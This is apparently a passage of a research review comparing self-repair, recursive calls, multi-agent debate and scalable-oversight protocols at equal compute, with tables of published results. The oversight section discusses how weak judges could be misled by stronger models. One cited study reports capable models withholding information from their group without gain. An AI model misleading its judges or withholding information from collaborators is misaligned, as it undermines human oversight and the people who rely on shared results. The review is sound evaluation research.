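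Repair is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than a new program would after a failure. Suppose a model solves half the problems in 80% of attempts and the other half in 10%. A first attempt passes 45% of the time. If it fails, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, and a new attempt passes only about 23% of the time. A repair that uses as much compute as a new program therefore has to succeed more than about 23% of the time, rather than 45%. Olausson and colleagues found that both repairs and new programs succeed more often on easier problems, so it is hard to predict which will do better.

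A count of programs leaves out the tokens in which the model explains its mistakes. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis counting all generated tokens and found the same broad pattern. Repair helped somewhat less when the model worked on one program at a time. A count of generated tokens still omits the text the model must reread for each repair, including the failed program and its error message, so it too favours repair.

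The weak point in self-repair seems to be diagnosing the error. When human programmers wrote the feedback for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6% of the repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 wrote its own. GPT-4's feedback was obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the humans' feedback in 7 of 80.

Feedback from a stronger model also let Code Llama and GPT-3.5 beat their own independent samples at every budget. This part of the study isn't an equal-compute comparison, because it counts tokens from the stronger and weaker models equally. In August 2023, output from GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as output from GPT-3.5. A developer with access to GPT-4 could also have it write the programs.

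Repair results on newer models look much better, but they are measured against a single attempt. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four repairs per problem and found gains of 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval. Independent samples would also raise the score, because a problem stays solved once any attempt passes.

Arimbur therefore compared four of the models with five independent samples per problem. In the table, the last column is an estimate of what the samples would have cost if sampling had stopped at the first program that passed:

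| Model | Repair solved | Samples solved | Repair tokens | Tokens for all five samples | Estimated tokens with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

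Repair matched or beat resampling on three of the four models and used fewer tokens on all four. Arimbur attributes the saving to repair generating only the corrected function. But the repair runs also stopped as soon as a program passed, while the baseline drew five samples for every problem, including those the first sample had solved.

If a fresh sample passes with probability p, a baseline that stops at the first success needs at most

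1 + 4(1 − p)

samples per problem on average. The estimates use each model's first-attempt pass rate for p and assume that samples have similar lengths. For Llama 3.3 70B, p is 0.829, so the baseline needs at most 1.7 samples instead of five. By this estimate, resampling would have used fewer tokens than repair on every model while solving the same problems.

The two accuracy gains for repair are then inconclusive, because repair had the larger budget. The gains are also small: four of 164 problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout. Two of Arimbur's runs with Llama 3.3 70B used the same repair prompt and reached 90.9% and 87.8% after two repairs. They differ by five problems, which is more than repair's lead over resampling with that model.

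Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Repair used temperature 0 and the samples used 0.8, and the study did not equalise tokens. The result supports the conclusion that newer models make good use of error messages, but it remains unclear whether repair beats a baseline that can stop early and use the saved compute on harder problems.

### Recursive calls on long inputs

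Recursive language models apply decomposition to inputs that a model can't handle well in one piece. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a system that stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The model receives the input's length and a short excerpt, then writes code to search the input, split it and call a model on the pieces. The code can make these calls in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of them.

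The tests covered questions about code repositories (CodeQA), research questions with 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and two sets that require the model to combine information from almost every line of the input (OOLONG) or from almost every pair of lines (OOLONG-Pairs). For GPT-5, these were the scores and average costs per task:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
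|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with the whole input | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Input as a variable, no further model calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Input as a variable, with model calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the costs as comparable, but they report the average spending of each method and don't set a common budget. They used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input, so similar costs in dollars don't imply similar numbers of tokens or operations.

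On the document task, the comparison with one call is weak evidence about the effect of compute. The inputs are 6 to 11 million tokens long and GPT-5 accepts 272,000, so the baseline couldn't read the material however much compute it was given. The middle row is more informative because it keeps the Python environment and removes the further calls. It still shows most of the improvement on code repositories and documents, so searching the input with code was evidently more important for these tasks than calling a model on parts of it.

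The further calls made a larger difference on tasks that use nearly all of the input. On OOLONG, they raised the score from 36 to 56 at a similar cost. That is only 12 points above the score for one call, and with 50 tasks the margin of error for this difference is about 14 points if the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5. The method also cost three times as much as one call, so a vote over three calls would be a useful baseline, but it is missing.

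Extra computation is unlikely to explain the result on OOLONG-Pairs. The recursive model cost about twice as much as one call and scored 58 instead of 0.1, and repeating a call that almost always fails is very unlikely to close that gap. Adding calls on parts of the input also halved the average cost compared with code alone. The set has only 20 questions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the benefit exists.

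The benefit also depends on the model. With Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B on code repositories, adding model calls lowered the score from 66 to 56 and raised the average cost from $0.18 to $0.92. On the document task, the model scored 44.7 with the added calls and 46.0 without them.

Theoretical work by Yang and colleagues helps explain this pattern. They note that when a model has to find one fact in a long text, the bottleneck is access to the text, and recursion helps only once the model can retrieve the relevant part. Zhang and colleagues' Python environment provides that access.

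Yang and colleagues also trained models to make recursive calls, one on logical satisfiability problems and another on positions from four-by-four Go. Accuracy on long problems improved while active contexts stayed small. On the logic problems, they compared a model fine-tuned on recursive solutions with models that were only prompted, so training could account for part of the gain. In the Go experiment, recursion also beat a chain of thought and a system confined to one context. Both experiments concern limits on active context, not total computation.

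### Decomposition with a cheaper model

A scheme can use more tokens than a single model and still cost much less if breaking up the task lets a small model do the work. Running SCOPE's decomposition on a cheap model, for example, cost 9 to 47 times less than giving a frontier model the whole task.

That saving may be reason enough for a buyer to choose the scheme if both options give acceptable quality. As evidence about decomposition, however, the ratio combines the effect of splitting the task with the difference in price between the models. If the cheaper model's tokens cost one fiftieth as much, a ninefold saving would mean that the scheme used more than five times as many tokens as the frontier model, while a 47-fold saving would mean roughly equal token use.

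An evaluator can separate the effect of decomposition from that of using a cheaper model by also running the cheap model on the undivided task, with as many attempts as the scheme's budget allows. If the cheap model fails on every attempt, decomposition made it usable. If a vote or a checker can get a correct answer from those attempts, the saving comes from choosing the cheaper model. The token count has to include discarded attempts, as Chen and colleagues' workflow-planning study showed.

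### Decomposition among people

Ought proposed factored cognition for machines and also tested it with people. In its work on evaluating arguments, each participant judged one step of an argument about a film review without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants identified some of the invalid arguments but often disagreed about whether a particular step was valid.

This experiment tests whether a person can judge a fragment with very little context. It doesn't compare the group with one reader who has the full review and as much time as all the participants combined.

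In Ought's relay experiments, programmers took turns working on a mathematical problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. A solved problem shows that useful work can be passed on this way. Measuring how much the handovers reduce performance would require comparing the team with one person who has the team's total time, the same control as in Ought's thought experiment.

Such a control would have to count reading time, just as a token budget should count repeated prompts. If each of twelve programmers spends four minutes understanding the notes, a two-hour relay leaves 72 minutes for new work. One programmer with two hours reads the problem once and can spend almost all the remaining time solving it.

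## When a structured scheme can beat a single model at equal compute

Each programmer in Ought's relay knew only what the previous programmers had written down. Agents that pass messages are limited in the same way, and Tran and Kiela argue from this that a single agent should do at least as well as several agents with the same thinking budget.

### Why messages add no information

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The argument has four steps:

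1. The agents compute M from C, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M.
2. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
3. Anyone who has C can copy whatever method a reader of M uses. They generate M from C as the agents would, apply the method, and make errors at the same rate.
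4. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

For example, if a worker's summary of a document omits a date, an agent who sees only the summary can't recover it, but a reader of the document can.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for debate. If every debater gets the same prompt, their exchange can't contain any information about the answer that isn't already in the prompt, no matter how long it runs.

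### Why the argument does not rank real systems

The lowest achievable error rate in step 4 is what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power would achieve. A prompt that states the product of two large primes determines both primes, but a model may still be unable to find them. Reasoning is computation that extracts an answer the context already determines, and models differ in how much they extract with a given number of tokens.

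Voting over independent samples from one prompt often raises accuracy, even though the samples also add no information about the answer. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to real models, because it would rule out this gain too.

The thinking budget doesn't appear in the proof. Step 3 even assumes that the single agent does extra work by generating the other agents' messages itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore points out that the theorem doesn't rank debate and voting at equal tokens. Tran and Kiela state that their argument assumes perfect use of the context, so the case for single agents in practice depends on their measurements, which the previous section covered.

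The argument also assumes that M is computed from C alone, which is false if another agent has a document, a tool or a trained model that the single agent lacks. A structured scheme can therefore win either by helping an imperfect reader use what is already in the context or by bringing in something new. In the second case, an evaluator has to check whether the single model could have had the same resource.

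### Contexts that are too long or too noisy

Tran and Kiela extend the theory to models that use only a damaged version of their context. By the data processing inequality, the messages still carry no more information than the full context, but they may carry more than the damaged version. A pipeline could therefore do better than a single agent whose access to its context is poor enough.

They tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B on four-step MuSiQue questions and a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The main text of their paper describes damage to the context before inference, but the procedure in the appendix damages only the model's own reasoning. The model wrote its reasoning, a program corrupted that text, and the model then answered from the corrupted version. The program deleted words, masked them, replaced tokens with random ones, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Without damage, the single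 agent scored 26.0% and the sequential pipeline 22.9%. With damage, the scores were:

| Damage | Single agent | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% deleted | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% deleted | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30% masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 50% masked | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 30% replaced | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
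| 10 irrelevant sentences | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| 20 irrelevant sentences | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The pipeline leads by more than half a point in only two of the twelve settings. The margin of error for each difference is about 2.1 points, assuming the systems disagreed about as often as they did without damage. Only the 2.5-point lead with 70% of tokens replaced exceeds that, and one such result among twelve is modest evidence.

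This lead also has a simpler explanation than better handling of noise. Heavy damage may just make the reasoning useless, as a tiny budget does. With only 100 thinking tokens and no damage, the single agent scored 20.0% and the pipeline 22.0%, almost the same as with 70% of tokens replaced. The pipeline also seems to have had a source of undamaged text that the single agent lacked, because the program corrupted the reasoning within each call but not the step outputs passed between workers.

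The experiment provides little evidence about long or noisy documents, since the prompts contained none. For long inputs, the best evidence still comes from tests of the recursive system by Zhang and colleagues. They also tested OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input stored in a file. OpenCode scored 94.0 on the research questions with 1,000 documents, slightly above the recursive system, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the recursive system scored 58. An agent that can search a file may therefore be enough when the answer depends on a few passages.

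### External checkers

A compiler or a set of unit tests can tell a model something it couldn't work out reliably from the prompt. In a debate, a checker can also block harmful changes of mind. In the earlier model of debate, a is the chance of correcting a wrong answer in each round and b is the chance of abandoning a right one. Suppose a checker accepts a share s of the good changes and a share e of the bad ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a round raises accuracy exactly when

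e < (a/b) · ((1 − p)/p) · s,

where p is the share of agents who are right before the round. In the earlier example, a was 30%, b was 20% and p was 75%, and discussion lowered accuracy. With a checker that accepts 90% of good changes, accuracy rises if the checker accepts fewer than 45% of bad ones. If it accepts 10% of them, accuracy rises to about 80% after one round and approaches 93% over many rounds.

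That improvement is over a debate without the checker, so a single-model baseline needs access to the checker too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists unequal tool access as one source of the positive results in the audit of published studies. In one comparison, the scores were 96.5% and 57.0%.

Decomposition is more likely to have an advantage when the checker can test intermediate steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, so a model that can check only finished attempts needs about 9.3 attempts on average, or 93 steps. If it can check each step and redo only the failures, it needs 12.5 steps on average. Splitting the task then saves most of the compute, but a single model working through the steps in order would save just as much as a team.

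This calculation assumes a reliable checker, without which tree search on the Game of 24 almost always failed.

### Models that make different mistakes

A second model can supply facts that the first never learned and would not reliably produce in any number of samples. Even without new facts, answers from different models may be less correlated than answers from one model, so each adds more to a vote. By the formula given earlier, lowering the correlation among five answers from 0.5 to 0.325 makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent answers instead of 1.7.

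Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. This lowered the correlation between correct answers by 0.175, but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. Lower correlation doesn't guarantee more accurate voting, because a weaker second model may also lower the average accuracy.

A vote across different models benefits from their making different mistakes, even without discussion, so it is the right baseline for a debate between them. Discussion could still improve on the vote if one model has a decisive fact and persuades the others, which would otherwise outvote it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats such gains as possible but not established by the audited studies.

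### Subtasks that can run in parallel

Some tasks have independent parts, such as collecting figures from several company reports. Dividing such a task among several agents can save tokens as well as time, because an agent that uses tools may reread its whole history at every step. If each of 40 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens, a single agent reads 1,000 tokens after the first call, 2,000 after the second and so on, for a total of 820,000. Four agents that make ten calls each read 55,000 tokens each, or 220,000 in total. The single agent could avoid most of this rereading by caching its history, so the saving is much smaller if the evaluator counts only uncached tokens. The four agents also need some tokens to divide the work and combine the results.

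Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when such division helps. They ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks that involve many steps of interaction with an environment, including financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game and software engineering. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team:

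- **Independent:** agents work in isolation, and the system combines their outputs.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns and checks the work.
- **Decentralised:** agents exchange messages as equals.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents who also talk to one another.

Centralised teams outperformed the single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, and decentralised teams outperformed it by 9.2% on web browsing. On planning, where each action depends on the results of earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a single agent's score from 30% to about 54%.

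The largest loss, 70%, occurred with independent agents, so discussion can't have caused it. Kim and colleagues suggest that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for the task. They give the same explanation for teams' poor results on tasks with many tools, such as office workflows with 16. Errors also spread further in independent teams, which amplified them 17.2 times. Centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

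Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already scored above 45%. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination overhead stays the same. Some of this pattern could be chance, because when a single agent scores high by luck, the measured gain from adding agents is smaller, even if the agent's true ability is no different.

Kim and colleagues report in the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of validation configurations on two coding benchmarks. They call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 18 comparisons on the same two benchmarks, and the team did better in five. If those were the validation configurations, always predicting no gain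 would have been right 72% of the time, which would make the threshold useful but less impressive than the 94% suggests.

Kim and colleagues describe the compute budgets as matched, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the matching as a limit on iterations, which doesn't fix the number of tokens. The gain on financial analysis is therefore good evidence that the type of task matters, but it doesn't establish an advantage at equal tokens.

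### Evidence that no agent has in full

Communication has the clearest theoretical advantage when each agent holds different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin flip, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two flips leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so a vote among the agents stays at 50% accuracy however many answers each agent samples. If two of them tell the third what they saw, the third can answer with certainty.

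If someone can put all the evidence into one prompt, the data processing argument applies again, and a single agent that reads everything is the natural baseline. Split evidence favours a multi-agent system only if something prevents pooling it, such as privacy rules or a limit on input length. Even then, the agents have to share the relevant facts and combine them correctly.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task, a type of problem that psychologists have used to study human groups since the 1980s. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, a candidate who was not the best. Another six criteria favoured the right candidate, and each agent saw only two of these. The experiment used 200 such problems:

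| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 samples, partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 samples, partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate, partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages about other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | – |
| One greedy call, all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat the 30-sample vote by 17.2 points (95% interval 12.0 to 22.8). The vote used 2.5% fewer tokens, too small a difference to explain the gap. By the usual standard for equal-compute comparisons, this would look like strong evidence that communication helps.

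### Why the win did not show that communication helped

The vote was a very weak baseline for this task. The shared criteria favoured the decoy, which made up 78.7% of first-round answers in exploratory logs. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, adding samples makes the vote less accurate. Here accuracy fell from 7.7% with five samples to 1.0% with 30, so giving the baseline more compute made debate look better.

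A system doesn't have to use its whole budget, so a fair baseline should be at least as accurate as the best vote over fewer answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's higher estimate of the accuracy voting could achieve was 14.8%, and debate beat it by 3.5 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 8.2. The test planned in advance used a lower estimate, 10.9%, and debate's lead of 7.3 points was statistically significant.

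Random choice is a stronger baseline than any of these votes. It uses almost no compute and no communication, so it counts toward the single-model frontier. The frontier is therefore at least 25%, and the estimated coordination effect is −6.8 points or lower. With 200 problems, the margin of error for the debate score is about 5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

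In the placebo condition, each agent read messages from debates about other problems. These messages couldn't contain useful evidence about the current problem, yet the placebo debate scored 6.5 points higher than the real debate. The irrelevant messages probably helped by disrupting agreement on the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time in the placebo. An agent that leaves the decoy and picks among the four candidates at random is right 25% of the time, compared with a vote that is right 1% of the time.

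The real debate may have improved on the vote in the same way, by making the answers less uniform, without the agents learning from one another's evidence. The comparison with the placebo doesn't prove this. The placebo used 48% more tokens, and the same four names appeared in every problem, so messages about other problems could still bias an agent towards a particular candidate. The 6.5-point difference is also close to the margin of error. But if the debate's advantage came from shared evidence, it should have scored above the placebo, and it scored below.

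Judging by the logs, the agents often failed to share what they knew. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6.0% of problems. This measure is strict, because six criteria were distributed among five agents with two each, so some criteria reached more than one agent and all six could come up without every agent mentioning both of its own. Still, even if the debate got all of those problems right, they would account for only 6 of its 18.2 points.

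The model could solve the problems when it had all the evidence in a single call, which used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The difficulty was in exchanging and combining the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, had the same difficulty in a smaller test of 50 problems. It solved every problem when it had all the evidence and none when the evidence was split. It put 94% of its text into private thinking that the other agents didn't see.

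Models may also withhold information they could easily share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test of eight models told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, the experimenters automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped these models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the necessary skill.

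A convincing test of communication would use a task on which the agents do share their evidence, and compare the debate with a placebo that uses as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's closest attempt split the evidence for 80 Python programming problems between agents and added an external check. Debate beat the placebo by 8.7 points, but the interval (−1.3 to 18.8) includes zero.

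## What to match when a weaker judge oversees stronger models

When the judge is weak and the model is strong, skipping the judge often uses the least compute to get an accurate answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of helping weak models choose between the answers of two stronger ones, using 620 questions on which exactly one of the strong models was right. With the best protocol, judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time. Always trusting the better of the two strong models would have been right 64.6% of the time, without any arguments or judge.

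*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well. But the judge provides no oversight, and the score only reflects how capable and truthful the model already is. If the model misled the judge on some questions, the judge would accept those answers too, and training on the judge's verdicts would reward every answer equally.

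An oversight scheme that scores below the strong model's own accuracy may therefore still be useful, but the comparison is worth reporting. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test whether a protocol outperforms simply deferring to the model. They asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers gave participants no overall advantage, but made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Overall accuracy hides this benefit, so an evaluator should also report accuracy on the questions the strong model gets wrong.

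### Four budgets and the questions they answer

An oversight scheme divides its compute between a judge and one or more stronger models, called experts here. An evaluator can hold four quantities equal, and each answers a different question:

- **The judge's tokens, or a human judge's time.** What is the best use of a limited amount of supervision?
- **The experts' tokens.** Does arguing against an opponent help the judge more than the same amount of advice without one?
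- **The number of answers generated.** Did the arguments help, or did the judge benefit from having more candidates to choose from?
- **The total.** Would the judge have done as well alone with the whole budget?

Theoretical work on debate is mostly about how much the judge must do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the aim as solving broad classes of problems with few queries to human judgment. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates. Like the PSPACE argument for debate, this bound does not count the debaters' computation.

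How much the choice of budget matters is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an expert has answered a question and a judge must decide whether the answer is right. The question, the answer, every speech and the judge's written verdict are each 500 tokens long, and the expert needs four times as much computation per token as the judge. Leaving out the first answer, which every arm of the comparison shares, the costs are:

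| What the judge gets | Judge tokens | Expert tokens | Lone checks for the same judge tokens | Lone checks for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 1,500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One critique | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| One consultant, two speeches | 2,500 | 3,500 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Debate, two speeches each | 3,500 | 8,000 | 2.3 | 23.7 |
| Two consultants with their own answers, two speeches each | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2.7 | 24 |

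If the evaluator matches only the judge's tokens, a judge working alone can check the answer about twice for every debate. Matching total tokens instead allows almost 24 checks, or one much longer chain of reasoning. Using two consultants closely matches debate on expert compute, because both arms use 8,000 expert tokens.

When the judge is a person, the total budget matters much less. If the debate costs 50 cents in tokens and the person earns $30 an hour, the whole token bill would buy one extra minute of their time. The main question is then whether reading the debate was a better use of the person's time than the alternatives.

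### How an assigned side weakens consultancy

The simplest baseline is the judge alone, either answering the question or checking a proposed answer. An evaluator can strengthen this baseline by letting the judge think longer or by taking a vote over several of its verdicts. Many consultancy studies assign the single expert, or consultant, a side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

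Suppose a judge accepts 90% of arguments for a right answer and 60% of arguments for a wrong one. If the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge is right in 90% of those cases and 40% of the others, which averages 65%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own side, and if it chooses correctly 84% of the time, the judge is right about 82% of the time. A debate that scored 75% would beat assigned consultancy by ten points and lose to open consultancy by seven, although both kinds of consultancy use the same compute.

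Assigned consultancy simulates a worst case in which the expert is as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth, and it provides enough wrong arguments to study how judges handle them. But as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, if debate outperforms it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared all of these arms except the one with two consultants and the one with a lone judge given a larger budget. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the expert and four models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but the researchers acknowledge that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

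Debate compared less favourably with the judge answering alone. It helped most judges on questions about an article that only the debaters could read, though judges that could read the article did best. On text questions with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters.

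When the consultant could choose its side, debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappeared. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate on questions about hidden articles, and at least as high on the rest. But judges in open debate were much better at noticing when the expert had chosen the wrong answer, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones. For a training signal, catching wrong answers may matter more.

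None of these comparisons matched compute. Each debater wrote four drafts of every speech and picked one, so a three-round debate took about 30 expert calls, while the lone judge answered once without written reasoning. Most of those calls seem unnecessary, because cutting the debate to one round made no significant difference and using one draft instead of four didn't substantially reduce accuracy. Asking the judges to reason in writing didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges that write out their own reasoning make less use of the experts' better arguments. Those judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so judges trained to reason at length may respond differently.

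Open consultancy can be made a stronger baseline by training the consultant to convince the evaluator. Recchia and colleagues note that Fabien Roger's original 2024 version included this training, which Roger considers important for a fair test. Even without this training, open consultancy was difficult to beat reliably in both their work and that of Kenton and colleagues.

### Debate against open consultancy on code and logic

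*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its main baseline. It tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where answers can be checked against hidden tests or an exact solution.

In each debate, a proposer solved the problem and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both then made two speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Consultancy had the same proposer and solution but no critic. Neither side had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which makes this form of consultancy a much fairer baseline than assigned consultancy.

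Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines precision (the share of items the judge puts in the category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging there that the judge finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it finds no incorrect solutions and so scores zero on that category.

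These were the differences in points of macro-F1:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Debate minus consultancy (95% interval) | One critique minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 |
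| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two, where the experiment could reliably have detected gains of about 3 to 5 points. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

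Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. For example, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The explanation fits all five pairings, but Elasky and colleagues found it by comparing those same pairings, so it needs testing on new ones.

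Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. In the example above, a single critique uses less than a quarter of the compute a full debate does, so it is the better choice for labelling answers. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

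With a critic present, the successful judges also scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so accepting the critic's opinion would have given nearly the same score. This is OpenTrust with the critic in place of the proposer. The transcripts show that these judges checked the critic's claims rather than just deferring. But the critics had no incentive to mislead, so the scores don't measure how well the judges would have resisted a misleading critic.

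### Whether extra compute explains the gain

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second consultant would do as much good as a critic. Two consultants independently solved each programming problem and defended their solutions. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a way to match the compute used to generate answers. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Pairing | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference (95% interval) |
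|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69.5 | 71.7 | +2.1 (−1.5 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 69.4 | 63.8 | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.2) |

They conclude that debate's advantage on code does not come from extra compute, but the differences they cite compare two consultants with one, not with debate. Debate gave no gain in the second pairing, so only the first pairing can test that conclusion. Debate scored 83.3 there, about 12 points more than two consultants, which suggests that a second one-sided expert is no substitute for a critic.

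The match is also imperfect. The critic in a debate doesn't produce its own solution, so two consultants generate more solutions than a debate does. The judge in the two-consultant arm also labels two different solutions, which is a different task from labelling one solution with twice as much help. Elasky and colleagues call the test preliminary and leave the logic puzzles for future work.

A stronger judge or a better prompt made much more difference than a second consultant. Elasky and colleagues had new judges assess the same transcripts from the Qwen3.5-122B debates. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution, and the simpler prompt left this out. The macro-F1 scores were:

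| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| One critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

The scores with a critic hardly changed, while those without one rose by up to 14 points. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt, 3.3 with the larger judge, and 1.9 with both, which is within the margin of error. The simpler prompt lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B, though, so it isn't better for every model.

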